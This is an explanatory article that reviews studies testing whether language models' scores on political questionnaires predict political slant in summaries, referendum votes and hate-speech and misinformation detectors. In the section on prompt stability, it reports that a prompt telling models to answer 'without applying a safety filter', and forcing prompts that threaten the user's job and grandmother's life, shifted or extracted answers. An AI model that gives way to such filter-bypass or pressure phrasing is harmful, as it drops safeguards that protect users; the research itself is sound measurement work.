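# Whether a language model's stated political opinions predict political slant in its work

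## Opinion questions, tasks and what it means for one to predict the other

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chat products such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since about the start of 2023, researchers have been giving the models political questionnaires, scoring the answers as they would a person's, and reporting where each model falls between left and right. Most models score left of centre. The evidence is mixed on how well these scores predict political slant in the models' ordinary work.

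A model's *stated opinion* is the position it gives when asked directly whether it agrees with a political statement. *Task slant* is a systematic political tilt in the output of a task that does not ask for an opinion. For example, a model's summaries of a debate might keep more of one side's arguments, or a content filter might catch insults against some groups more often than insults against others. Researchers call practical tasks like these *downstream tasks*. Both terms, stated opinion and task slant, describe a model's output and do not imply that the model believes anything.

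People often draw conclusions about a model's work from its stated opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, observe that questionnaire results circulate widely in public debate and inform discussions of AI governance, and that readers often take a left-leaning score as evidence that developers built their own politics into the product. But Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that real users do not typically ask chatbots survey questions. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that nearly 80 per cent of conversations are for practical guidance, looking for information or writing. OpenAI has an interest in playing down such questionnaires, but its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* fairly notes that they cover "only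 a narrow slice of everyday use".

It is still reasonable to care about the scores, because the same training shapes a model's opinions and its summaries, so a tilt in one might well appear in the other. Pikuliak (2024) doubts this inference in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*. Questionnaires work on people partly because a person's opinions tend to be consistent with each other. He argues that language models often produce a mixture of contradictory ideologies, so their answers to survey questions may be a poor guide to anything else.

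### From one questionnaire item to a score

The most visible questionnaire in this research is the Political Compass Test, a public website that dates from 2001. It has 62 propositions on the economy, society, religion, sex and the respondent's view of country and world. The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site returns an economic score from left (-10) to right (+10) and a social score from libertarian (-10) to authoritarian (+10). Together the scores place the respondent in one of four quadrants. *PRISM* (2024), which presents a method for auditing language models, gives Stalin (authoritarian left), Churchill (authoritarian right), Gandhi (libertarian left) and Hayek (libertarian right) as examples.

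Röttger and colleagues ask a model for its opinion on a proposition, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and list four numbered answers. Chat models often reply that an AI has no opinions, or they argue both sides, which the test cannot score. So researchers usually add a *forced choice*, an instruction to pick one of the options. Ten of the twelve studies that Röttger and colleagues found in a review up to February 2024 did this. The other two allowed an *open-ended answer*, a reply in the model's own words, and used a second program to classify it as agreement or disagreement.

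The website does not publish how it turns answers into scores, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. On 50 held-out sets, the formula was off by about 0.003 of a point. It is a weighted sum in which 18 items count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one, about monopolies in a free market, towards neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. (Eighteen times 1.11 is about 20, the full width of the scale, and so is 43 times 0.47.) If the tax item has the average economic weight and its four answers are evenly spaced, they are worth about -0.56, -0.19, +0.19 and +0.56 points, so answering "disagree" moves the model about 0.19 points to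 the left.

In their main experiment Debevc and colleagues do not let the model write anything at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they read off the probabilities of the four answer labels and average the points accordingly:

item score = sum over the four answers of (probability of the answer × its points)

A model that gives probabilities of 30, 50, 15 and 5 per cent to the four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would score about -0.20 on the tax item. This method distinguishes a model that barely prefers "disagree" from one that is nearly certain of it.

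Studies usually place language models in the libertarian-left quadrant, though the exact position changes with the wording of the prompt. David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gives averages of -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis for 24 models. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues audited newer models and found 96.3 per cent of them in the same quadrant.

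Distance from zero is not the same as distance from the political centre. The test has changed little since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that the average citizen of any particular country would score zero today. A model can also score near zero without being moderate, because random answers average out there. The smallest model in their study, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored close to zero. When they checked its individual answers, half pointed towards the libertarian left and half away from it, as random answering would produce.

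### Base models, instruction tuning and role prompts

Developers first train a chat model only to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Further training, called *instruction tuning*, turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests, and it can also change the model's stated opinions. Sakhawat and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3, using answer probabilities because base models often fail to give a usable reply. In the version with 70 billion parameters, the economic score moved well to the left, from -0.49 to -4.24, while the social score moved towards the authoritarian end, from -4.31 to -2.72. The version with 8 billion parameters moved in the same directions, though its economic score hardly changed (-0.62 to -0.99). These results cover only one family of models, so they are weak evidence about tuning in general, but they do count against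 the claim that tuning pushes a model towards the libertarian left on both axes.

A *role prompt* takes much less work. It is an instruction to answer as a person with a given political outlook, such as a libertarian who favours free markets. It does not change the model's parameters and works only while the instruction is in the prompt.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The most natural reading of "scores predict slant" is that, across models, those that score further left show more left slant in their tasks. This can be false even when every model leans the same way. The table below uses invented data. Its last column gives the percentage of each model's news summaries that judges found tilted left minus the percentage they found tilted right.

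| Invented model | Economic score | Net left tilt of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | -6 | 9 |
| B | -4 | 15 |
| C | -3 | 5 |
| D | -1 | 11 |

All four models score left and all four write summaries that slant left, so the score predicts the direction correctly every time. But the correlation between score and summary slant is exactly zero. An editor who used the questionnaire to choose the least slanted model would pick D, whose summaries are the second most slanted of the four. The agreement in direction is also weak evidence, because no model in the table scores right. Anything that tilted all the summaries left, including something in the news articles, would produce the same agreement.

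Real samples have this problem too, since scores vary little when nearly every model sits in one quarter of the compass. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant link across 26 models between questionnaire scores and errors in labelling the slant of news articles. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) placed eight leading models on Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates, and then had the models vote yes or no on 48 real referendums after reading a summary from the official booklet. Here too, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its votes sided more with the Social Democrats or with the right-wing Swiss People's Party (rank correlation -0.25, p = 0.55).

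I would not rely heavily on that number alone, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual 5 per cent test. Only a very strong correlation could have passed.

A referendum vote is also closer to a stated opinion than a summary or a news label is. The more telling result is that even the models' shared lean did not carry over from Smartvote to the referendums. On Smartvote the models agreed most with the parties of the left, but on the referendums most of them agreed most with the centre.

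A comparison across issues needs only one model. It tests whether the model's work slants most on the issues where its stated opinions are strongest. If the model strongly supports legal abortion and only mildly supports higher taxes, its summaries of abortion stories should slant more than its summaries of budget stories. A total score cannot test this because, as Debevc and colleagues note, a model can reach the middle of the compass through mild answers throughout or through strong answers that cancel out. Barmettler cites work by Ceron and colleagues in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. If those models' answers on crime accurately predicted the slant of their crime stories, a forecast based on their overall position would get the direction wrong.

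In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's stated opinion, with a role prompt or further training on partisan text, and checks whether the task output changes too. Unlike either comparison, this gives the researcher control over the supposed cause, but only if the stated opinion actually changes. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as an authoritarian leftist, about 74 per cent of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48 per cent of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, roughly what chance would give (averages that leave out the one-billion-parameter model). A task result under that role prompt is therefore weak evidence about the effect of authoritarian opinions.

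Even if training changes both a model's stated opinions and its work, that doesn't show that one change caused the other. Partisan text might teach a model to favour tax cuts and separately teach it to overlook insults against certain groups. Pikuliak makes a stronger objection to a 2023 training experiment by Feng and colleagues. The two versions of a model with the most different task results, one trained on left-wing news and the other on right-wing Reddit posts, both scored in the authoritarian-left quarter of the political compass. He takes this to mean that the training changed the model's work but the compass score didn't reflect the change.

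### What counts as no slant

To call a summary slanted, a researcher needs a baseline, meaning some idea of what an unslanted summary would look like. An error in the baseline affects some claims more than others. Suppose the judges in the invented table were too quick to see a left slant, and a fairer panel would score every model ten points lower. Models A and C would then slant right, at -1 and -5, and the claim that all four models slant left would be false. The correlation with the questionnaire would still be zero, because subtracting the same amount from every model's score doesn't change it. Comparisons across models can therefore hold even when the baseline is wrong, as long as the error is the same for every model.

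One common baseline is a set of expert labels. Sakhawat and colleagues compare the models' judgements of news articles with labels from Ground News, which combines bias ratings of news outlets from several monitoring organisations. They treat the labels as a proxy for institutional consensus rather than as the truth, which seems right because a label for a whole outlet can be wrong about a single article. When a model sees a left tilt in an article from a centrist outlet, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the model or the label is wrong.

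Researchers can partly avoid relying on expert judgement by balancing the input. For their hate-speech test, Debevc and colleagues used 666 hateful and 666 harmless messages for each of ten *target groups*, the people whom a hateful message attacks. If a model misses more of the hate against one group, the number of examples cannot be the reason, but their difficulty can, since the insults against one group may be blunter than those against another. In summaries, giving two parties equal space can itself be disputed, because someone may object that one party's claims are false.

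Voting advice offers a firmer baseline, because a *voting advice application* matches a voter's answers with the positions of parties by a published rule. Anyone can work out which party a set of answers leads to and compare that with what a model recommends. But somebody had to choose the rule, and other rules give other numbers. Barmettler scores agreement on Smartvote as

agreement = 100 × (1 - average of (model's answer - party's answer)² / 100²)

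where "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. A model that answers "rather yes" where a party's politicians answer "rather no" is 50 points away from them, and the formula gives 75 per cent agreement on a question where the two are on opposite sides. Plain differences without the squaring would give 50 per cent, and the yes-or-no count that he uses for the referendums would give zero. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points between the questionnaire and the referendums, and Barmettler warns that part of such drops comes from the change of scale. Dropping the squares on the questionnaire left each model's ordering of the parties almost unchanged, so the ordering is safer to rely on than the percentages.

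## How stable a model's stated opinions are

A questionnaire score cannot predict much unless a model gets roughly the same score when the questions are slightly reworded. Röttger and colleagues tested this in January 2024, on models that are now old, and concluded that the Political Compass Test may be closer to a spinning arrow than to a reliable instrument when applied to language models. Two 2026 audits of newer models seem to contradict each other. The wording of the prompt hardly affects the score in one but has a clear effect in the other.

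### Answers without a forced choice

Before 2024, few researchers had tested whether a model's stated opinions changed with the prompt. Only three of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had done so. In one of the three, Hartmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when they negated the propositions. All twelve studies tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model.

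Röttger and colleagues then gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four answers, without telling them to pick one. They counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one answer. Two versions of Mistral 7B had the highest rates of valid replies, at 76 and 71 per cent. The Llama 2 models ranged from 6.5 to 45 per cent, and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid replies. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 went on to argue both sides, and only six were refusals.

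Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its answer is poor evidence about the model itself. This is a good argument against calling forced answers a model's true values. It is a weaker argument against using them for prediction, because a forced answer could still reveal a slight lean that shows up elsewhere, much as pollsters learn something by pressing undecided voters to choose.

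The wording of the forcing instruction also determined which models a researcher could score. The mildest of four instructions was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80 per cent of the time under all four, while the two GPT-4 versions gave almost none under any. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. This part of the experiment counted only valid answers, so it does not show whether more pressure moves a model to the left or right.

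The political content of the answers changed with the wording of the opening question. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of it, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion", and tried them on the two models that gave the most valid answers. Mistral scored -3.6 on the economic axis and -5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", but -6.0 and -3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the proposition. GPT-3.5 moved from -1.5 and -1.9 to -3.2 and -4.4. Each shift is about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout.

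Last, they removed the list of answers and asked for open-ended responses, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing from the list and mostly disagreed when writing freely. For Mistral the number was 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. This one-sided pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing in one format, or of disagreeing in the other, than a change of political outlook. The habit has political effects because of how the test words its propositions. About two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic items went to the right, and 85 per cent of its changes on social items went in the libertarian direction. For Mistral, both figures were about 70 per cent. Since most writing tasks are more like the blog post than the list, a forced-choice score could overstate how far left such a model's essays would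 be.

### Negated statements and separate policy areas

A model that agrees with both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should not rise" has no usable opinion on taxes, even if it gives the same two answers every time. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested for such contradictions with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They gave each statement three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite worded without "not". They also varied the instruction, swapped the order of the two possible answers, and drew 30 replies to every prompt. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements for comparison.

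The table gives the paraphrase and negation results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. A perfectly consistent respondent would score 1 on paraphrases and -1 on negations, and random answers would score about 0 on both. The last column shows the percentage of statements on which a model gave the same answer under all six instructions.

| Respondent | Paraphrases | Negations | Same answer under six instructions |
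|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | -0.10 | 57% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | -0.27 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | -0.36 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | -0.69 | not tested |

The largest Llama model was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but only about half as consistent on negations. A paraphrase test alone would not have revealed this inconsistency, because a model that agrees with nearly every statement passes such a test easily.

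Ceron and colleagues kept only the statements on which a model passed every test and analyzed them by policy area. Every model matched left-leaning parties best overall. Llama 2 13B and the two largest models leaned left on welfare and the environment but right on law and order. None of the models took a clear position on restricting migration. Ceron and colleagues found political biases, meaning reliable preferences on particular policies, but not a political worldview, which would require those preferences to fit together.

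The law-and-order result needs the most caution. The three people who sorted statements into policy areas agreed least about that category (0.58, compared with 0.88 for migration), and most of the models tended to agree with whatever statement they got.

### Ten rewordings and 300 configurations

Sakhawat and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test on seven newer models, using ten opening questions from the 2024 experiments. They gave the models the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items). On the economic axis of 8Values, differences between models accounted for 98.1 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences in wording for 0.4 per cent. On the two axes of the Political Compass Test, differences between models accounted for 97 and 95 per cent. Wording accounted for about 2 per cent or less in every case.

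The authority scale of SapplyValues is an exception to the headline figure of more than 90 per cent, as the model accounted for only 73 per cent of the variation there. Wording again explained just 1 per cent, which leaves about 26 per cent that neither explains.

Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They also varied the instruction, the text introducing the test, the order of the answers and whether the answers were labelled with letters or numbers. This gave many thousands of possible combinations per model, so they sampled 300 for each model at each of three levels of numerical precision. The sampling method spread the draws evenly, so each language came up about 21 times in 300. Language typically shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the instruction, the introduction and the order of the answers had detectable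 effects in every model except the smallest. With so many runs, even a trivial effect is statistically significant, as Debevc and colleagues note, so an effect's size in points matters more than its significance.

These results are compatible, partly because the share of variance attributed to the model depends on which models are in the sample. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six models scored between -2.5 and -6.3. Variation within a model looks small beside differences that large. Sakhawat and colleagues publish each model's average and standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), which allows a rough check. The table shows what share of the variance in economic scores would come from differences between models under two amounts of variation within a model, with and without Grok.

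| Wobble within a model | All seven models | Without Grok |
|---|---|---|
| As measured over ten rewordings (0.1 to 0.4 points) | 99% | 97% |
| 0.8 points, the upper end of the language effect | 94% | 74% |

Leaving out Grok makes little difference when only the opening question changes, but a large difference once the variation is as great as that between languages in the Gemma and Qwen models. The range of prompts therefore explains more of the disagreement than the range of models does, and together they can make a very stable score only moderately stable.

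The seven-model test used a narrow range of prompts. Only the ten opening questions varied, while the rest of the English template stayed the same, describing the task as a standardised academic survey and requiring a single answer code. Under these conditions, newer models do seem steadier than the old ones. Ten random draws usually span about three standard deviations, so the standard deviations in the table's first row correspond to a range of about 0.4 to 1.2 points. In 2024, the same kind of rewording moved Mistral by 2.4 points on that axis and GPT-3.5 by 1.7.

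Even in this audit, one model's average score shifted after a small change to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged -5.3 on the economic axis over ten runs without an opening question, then -6.3 over the ten versions that had one. The opening question may have caused the shift, or Google may have updated the model in between. The wording share would capture neither effect, because it compares the ten versions only with each other.

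A model's stated opinion also depends on how the researcher selects its answer. Röttger and colleagues set their models to always give the most probable reply. A model that gives "agree" a 51 per cent probability can then switch to "disagree" after a tiny change to the prompt, although its probabilities have hardly moved. Debevc and colleagues found that selecting answers in this way made the Qwen models more sensitive to the prompt but had little effect on the Gemma models. Some of the contradictory answers from 2024 may therefore have come from models that were almost evenly split between the two replies.

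Some prompts can shift a model's stated opinions considerably. One introduction told the models to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing, this introduction moved the social score 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end in all twelve versions tested. Agreement with the proposition that "our race" has many superior qualities rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

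Writing out an answer also shifted the scores. With Qwen's reasoning mode on, its scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities directly. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. But the economic shift is opposite to the one in the 2024 open-ended answers, so no standard correction would turn a multiple-choice score into a free-text one.

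### What the numbers on the compass stand for

A stable score can still measure something other than what its label suggests. Over many tests, random answers to the Political Compass Test average out at the centre because the points for agreeing and disagreeing with each proposition balance. But in a single test, they typically miss the centre by about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, according to the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed. The economic score varies more because it rests on fewer, more heavily weighted items.

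A model's habit of choosing the same answer every time can also look like a political position. Agreement counts towards the left on half of the economic items and towards the right on the other half, so someone who strongly disagrees with everything scores zero. The social items split 31 to 12, so the same respondent ends up 4.4 points from the centre. A model that always picks the first option on the list would therefore get a social score well away from the centre, regardless of what the propositions are about. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the order of their labels, or both, and averaged the results, which cancels out any preference for a place on the list.

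Once they had done this, the larger models still leaned to the libertarian left, and the lean was visible in individual answers. In the largest Gemma model, about 70 per cent of the answers on each axis pointed that way, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the lean is not a product of formatting, though roughly three answers in ten pointed the other way.

The social axis tracked cultural progressivism more closely than attitudes to state power, which its labels suggest it measures. Sakhawat and colleagues compared it with SapplyValues, which scores authority and cultural progressivism separately. After they aligned the direction of the scales, the social axis correlated at 0.719 with progressivism and 0.027 with authority in the seven-model test. Among the 26 models of the main audit, the correlations were similar in size, at 0.643 and 0.054. The economic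 axis, by contrast, correlated above 0.9 with the economic scales of both other questionnaires.

The content of the test probably explains much of this. It has whole pages of questions on personal values, religion and sex, including whether abstract art is art and whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. A model can give progressive answers to all of these without having a particular view on surveillance or obedience.

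Instruction tuning moved both sizes of Llama-3 towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass Test but made both more progressive on SapplyValues, by 2.2 points in the smaller model and 5.9 in the larger. If the Political Compass Test's social axis simply measured progressivism, the two scores should have moved together. The link between these scores across different models evidently does not hold for changes within one model, at least in the Llama-3 family.

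The economic result is more consistent, since tuning moved both model sizes to the left on all three questionnaires. The size of the shift is less certain for the smaller model. Using answer probabilities, Sakhawat and colleagues measured its economic shift on the Political Compass Test as 0.37 points. But the tuned model scored -0.99 by that method and -3.65 when it answered ordinary prompts. This gap is about seven times the shift, so anyone who compared a base model scored one way with a tuned model scored the other way would badly misjudge the effect of tuning. For the larger model, the gap is about half a point and the shift is 3.75, so that result is much more reliable.

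### What instability does to a correlation

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the task measure)

Here r is a correlation, and reliability is the share of a measure's variance that would come back if someone measured the same models again. Suppose that stated opinion and task slant really correlate at 0.6 across models, that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and that the measure of task slant has one of 0.7. The correlation that a researcher should expect to see is

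0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

A correlation across 26 models must reach about 0.39 to pass the usual 5 per cent test. The expected correlation is almost exactly that, so a study of this size would miss a fairly strong link about half the time. Raising the questionnaire's reliability to 0.97 lifts the expected correlation to 0.49, and the study would then find the link about three times in four.

The right reliability figure for the formula depends on what changes between the questionnaire and the task. For an English-language task with a tight answer format, the high figures from the seven-model test are reasonable. Averaging over repeated runs raises them further. Sakhawat and colleagues did this before looking for a link with the labelling of news, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain why they found none. If the task is an essay in Slovenian, the variation that Debevc and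 colleagues measured is more relevant and the reliability is lower, though nobody has yet measured by how much for a wide range of models.

The formula accounts only for random error. If every model agrees too readily with listed options to the same degree, all the scores shift together and the correlation does not change. But if some models do this more than others, the scores partly measure readiness to agree, and repeating the test will not remove that effect.

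Random error also can't explain why the social axis barely correlates with the SapplyValues authority scale. If we take the share of variance due to the model as each measure's reliability (0.73 for the authority scale and about 0.95 for the social axis), a true correlation of 0.7 would still be measured as 0.58, far above the observed 0.027. To forecast how a model will summarise a story about police powers, a researcher would do better to ask it about police powers than to look up its score on a libertarian-authoritarian scale.

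## Partisan training text and the detection of hate speech and misinformation

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) is the study researchers cite most often for a link between political leaning and task slant. Feng, Park and colleagues trained copies of one model on left-wing or right-wing text, scored each copy on the Political Compass Test, and then made a hate speech detector and a misinformation detector from each copy. The paper won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

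Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at recognising hate against minorities and stricter with misinformation from right-wing media, and that right-leaning models show the opposite pattern. Their tables support the claim about hate speech in only one sense of "better" and provide very little support for the claim about misinformation.

### Training and scoring the partisan versions

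The model was the smaller version of RoBERTa, released in 2019, with about 125 million parameters. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation. It learned language by predicting missing words from the text on both sides, and further training continues the same task on new text.

For the new material, Feng and colleagues collected six bodies of text: news articles and Reddit posts, each from the left, the centre and the right. They sorted the news using AllSides, a website that rates media bias, and the Reddit posts using lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums from earlier research, with non-political forums as the centre. Each Reddit collection had between 800,000 and 950,000 posts. They ran a hate-speech filter over all the text to avoid creating hateful models. The filter also suited their aim of finding out whether text that is not openly hateful can still produce unwanted biases.

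Since RoBERTa can't answer questions, the researchers scored its stated opinions by putting each of the 62 propositions into a template that ended "I ___ with this statement". From the ten most likely words for the gap, they added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", and separately those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". They then rescaled the two totals to sum to one. The larger total decided the answer, and a difference above 0.3 made it a strong answer. For example, totals of 0.50 for agreement and 0.30 for disagreement become 0.625 and 0.375. The difference is 0.25, so the answer is "agree" rather than "strongly agree".

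Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved the original RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to -3.03. This was by far the most striking shift, and Feng and colleagues describe most of the others as relatively small. In their tests, neither longer training nor more text pushed the scores towards the ends of the scale.

A change in how readily a model agrees with statements could produce much of a six-point shift. In the formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, strongly agreeing with every statement gives a score about 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end, and strongly disagreeing with every statement gives a score equally far towards the libertarian end. The economic score is zero in both cases. A model that went from mostly answering "agree" to mostly answering "disagree" could therefore move from the authoritarian to the libertarian side of the social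 axis without any change specific to politics.

The results for the wider set of models in the study also fit this explanation. On average, their scores were 2.97 points from zero on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because people online discuss social issues more than economic ones. That may be right, but models that agreed or disagreed with every proposition would also score further from zero on the social axis. The answers were moderately stable across paraphrases and different prompts, but those checks would not reveal a habit of agreeing, whereas negating the propositions would.

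### Overall accuracy

Feng and colleagues then trained each version further on labelled examples of a single task (*fine-tuning*). The hate-speech examples came from *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which combined four existing datasets and sorted the posts by target group. The collection has 159,872 posts, 30 per cent of them hateful. Feng and colleagues used 76,736 posts for fine-tuning and 63,952 for the final test. The misinformation data had 29,556 items, about half of them false, with 5,911 in the test. Every version had the same labelled examples and training settings.

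The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of hateful (or false) material the detector catches and the percentage of harmless (or true) material it lets through.

| Version of RoBERTa | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.74 | 88.80 |
| Left news | 88.75 | 88.61 |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 |
| Right news | 88.45 | 86.51 |
| Right Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 |

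The five versions scored within half a point of each other on hate speech detection. They differed more on misinformation, where the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 2.8 points below the original. The version trained on left-wing Reddit posts also did significantly worse than the original, and no partisan version did better.

Extra training can lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to partisanship. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) compared RoBERTa with a version adapted to political text and another adapted to many languages. The adapted versions often did no better than the original and sometimes did worse. Feng and colleagues could have measured this effect with the centre versions they trained and placed on the compass, but they report task results only for the original and the four partisan versions. If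 the version trained on non-political Reddit posts had also lost two points on misinformation, the politics of right-wing Reddit would explain little of the drop.

### Hate speech by target group

An average across all posts can hide large differences between target groups, which are the study's main evidence for task slant. The table gives results for five of the ten groups. The figures match plain accuracy, which is the percentage of posts in a group's test set, both hateful and harmless, that the detector labelled correctly.

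| Version | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 87.82 | 85.63 | 86.22 |
| Left Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 87.65 | 86.20 | 85.13 |
| Right news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 89.62 | 86.93 | 86.35 |
| Right Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 87.65 | 83.69 | 86.86 |
| Posts in the test | 11,776 | 7,000 | 1,224 | 1,232 | 1,560 |

Feng and colleagues write that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results fit the claim about minorities. Both left versions beat both right versions on hate speech against Black people, LGBTQ+ people, Muslims, Asian people, Latinx people and women, with mixed results only for Jews.

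The second half is much weaker. On men, the right-Reddit version is the worst of the four by nearly two points, and the two left versions average slightly better than the two right versions. On white people, the right versions score higher, but right news beats left news by only 0.13 points, or two posts out of 1,560. On Christians, right news is clearly the best, but right Reddit ties with left Reddit for last.

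Most of these gaps are between one and three points, and how much they mean depends on the size of the test set. The gap between the best and worst version is 1.9 points on Black people, or about 220 posts, and is very unlikely to come from chance in the selection of posts. The gap on white people is almost as wide, at 1.7 points, but it amounts to 27 posts and equals the usual margin of error for accuracy on a test of that size.

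Plain accuracy also combines two errors, missing abuse and flagging harmless posts, which affect a website very differently. Feng and colleagues report the two separately in an appendix. The next table shows the percentage of hateful posts that each version caught.

| Version | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 84.67 | 82.77 | 74.08 | 70.92 | 72.18 |
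| Left Reddit | 87.00 | 85.18 | 74.08 | 73.91 | 75.94 |
| Right news | 85.26 | 82.77 | 81.69 | 76.63 | 72.59 |
| Right Reddit | 87.39 | 84.98 | 79.44 | 71.47 | 73.01 |

The right-Reddit version caught the most hate against Black people but had the lowest accuracy on that test set, because it also flagged about 12 per cent of the harmless posts, compared with about 8 per cent for the left-news version. For hate against white people, the left-Reddit version caught the most but had the lowest accuracy.

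Feng and colleagues warn that a filter less sensitive to offensive posts about women than to those about men would expose women to more toxic content. Of their four versions, the left-news version missed the most hate against women. It caught 74.5 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for the right-Reddit version. Anyone who read only the accuracy table would expect the opposite, because the left-news version scores higher there (86.81 against 86.03). A website that used the right-Reddit version would have less abuse of women and Black people but would wrongly remove more harmless posts.

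The versions differed most clearly in how much hate against Christians they missed. Of 355 hateful posts (a total calculated from the percentages), the version trained on right-leaning news caught 290 and each left version caught 263. Both left versions missed a post in the appendix that calls for it to be legal to shoot Catholics, while both right versions flagged it. Feng and colleagues chose the appendix examples because the versions disagreed on them, so they don't show how often such disagreements happen.

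The two right versions, taken together, also caught more of the hate against Jews and Muslims, so sympathy with one's own side may not explain the result on Christians. Whether the target is a religious group seems to matter more here than whether it is a dominant one. Yoder and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the posts themselves. When they trained a detector on hate against one group and tested it on another, performance often fell from above 70 to below 40 on a 100-point scale. The detectors formed three clusters, for race, religion, and gender and sexuality, and there was no clear cluster for white people, men and Christians. Right-wing text may contain more discussion of religion, which would make models trained on it better at recognising insults about religion. Nobody has checked this, but it would produce uneven detection without any political preference between the groups.

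### Misinformation by news source

Feng and colleagues broke down the misinformation results by news outlet. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all ten outlets. Feng and colleagues did not report the number of items for each outlet, but it can be calculated from the appendix figures on missed and wrongly flagged items.

| Outlet | Items | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
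|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffington Post (left) | 142 | 89.44 | 88.73 | 89.44 | 90.85 |
| New York Times (left) | 158 | 86.08 | 83.54 | 86.71 | 86.71 |
| CNN (left) | 185 | 87.57 | 84.86 | 89.19 | 90.81 |
| NPR (left) | 77 | 89.61 | 92.21 | 90.91 | 84.42 |
| Guardian (left) | 45 | 82.22 | 84.44 | 86.67 | 84.44 |
| Fox News (right) | 87 | 93.10 | 89.66 | 88.51 | 91.95 |
| Washington Examiner (right) | 28 | 92.86 | 96.43 | 85.71 | 96.43 |
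| Breitbart (right) | 46 | 91.30 | 80.43 | 89.13 | 84.78 |
| Washington Times (right) | 34 | 82.35 | 91.18 | 82.35 | 85.29 |
| National Review (right) | 27 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 92.59 | 96.30 |

Some of these samples are very small. On National Review, the versions differ by at most one item. On Breitbart, the best and worst versions both lean left, with 42 and 37 correct out of 46, so knowing that a model leaned left would not help predict its accuracy on Breitbart.

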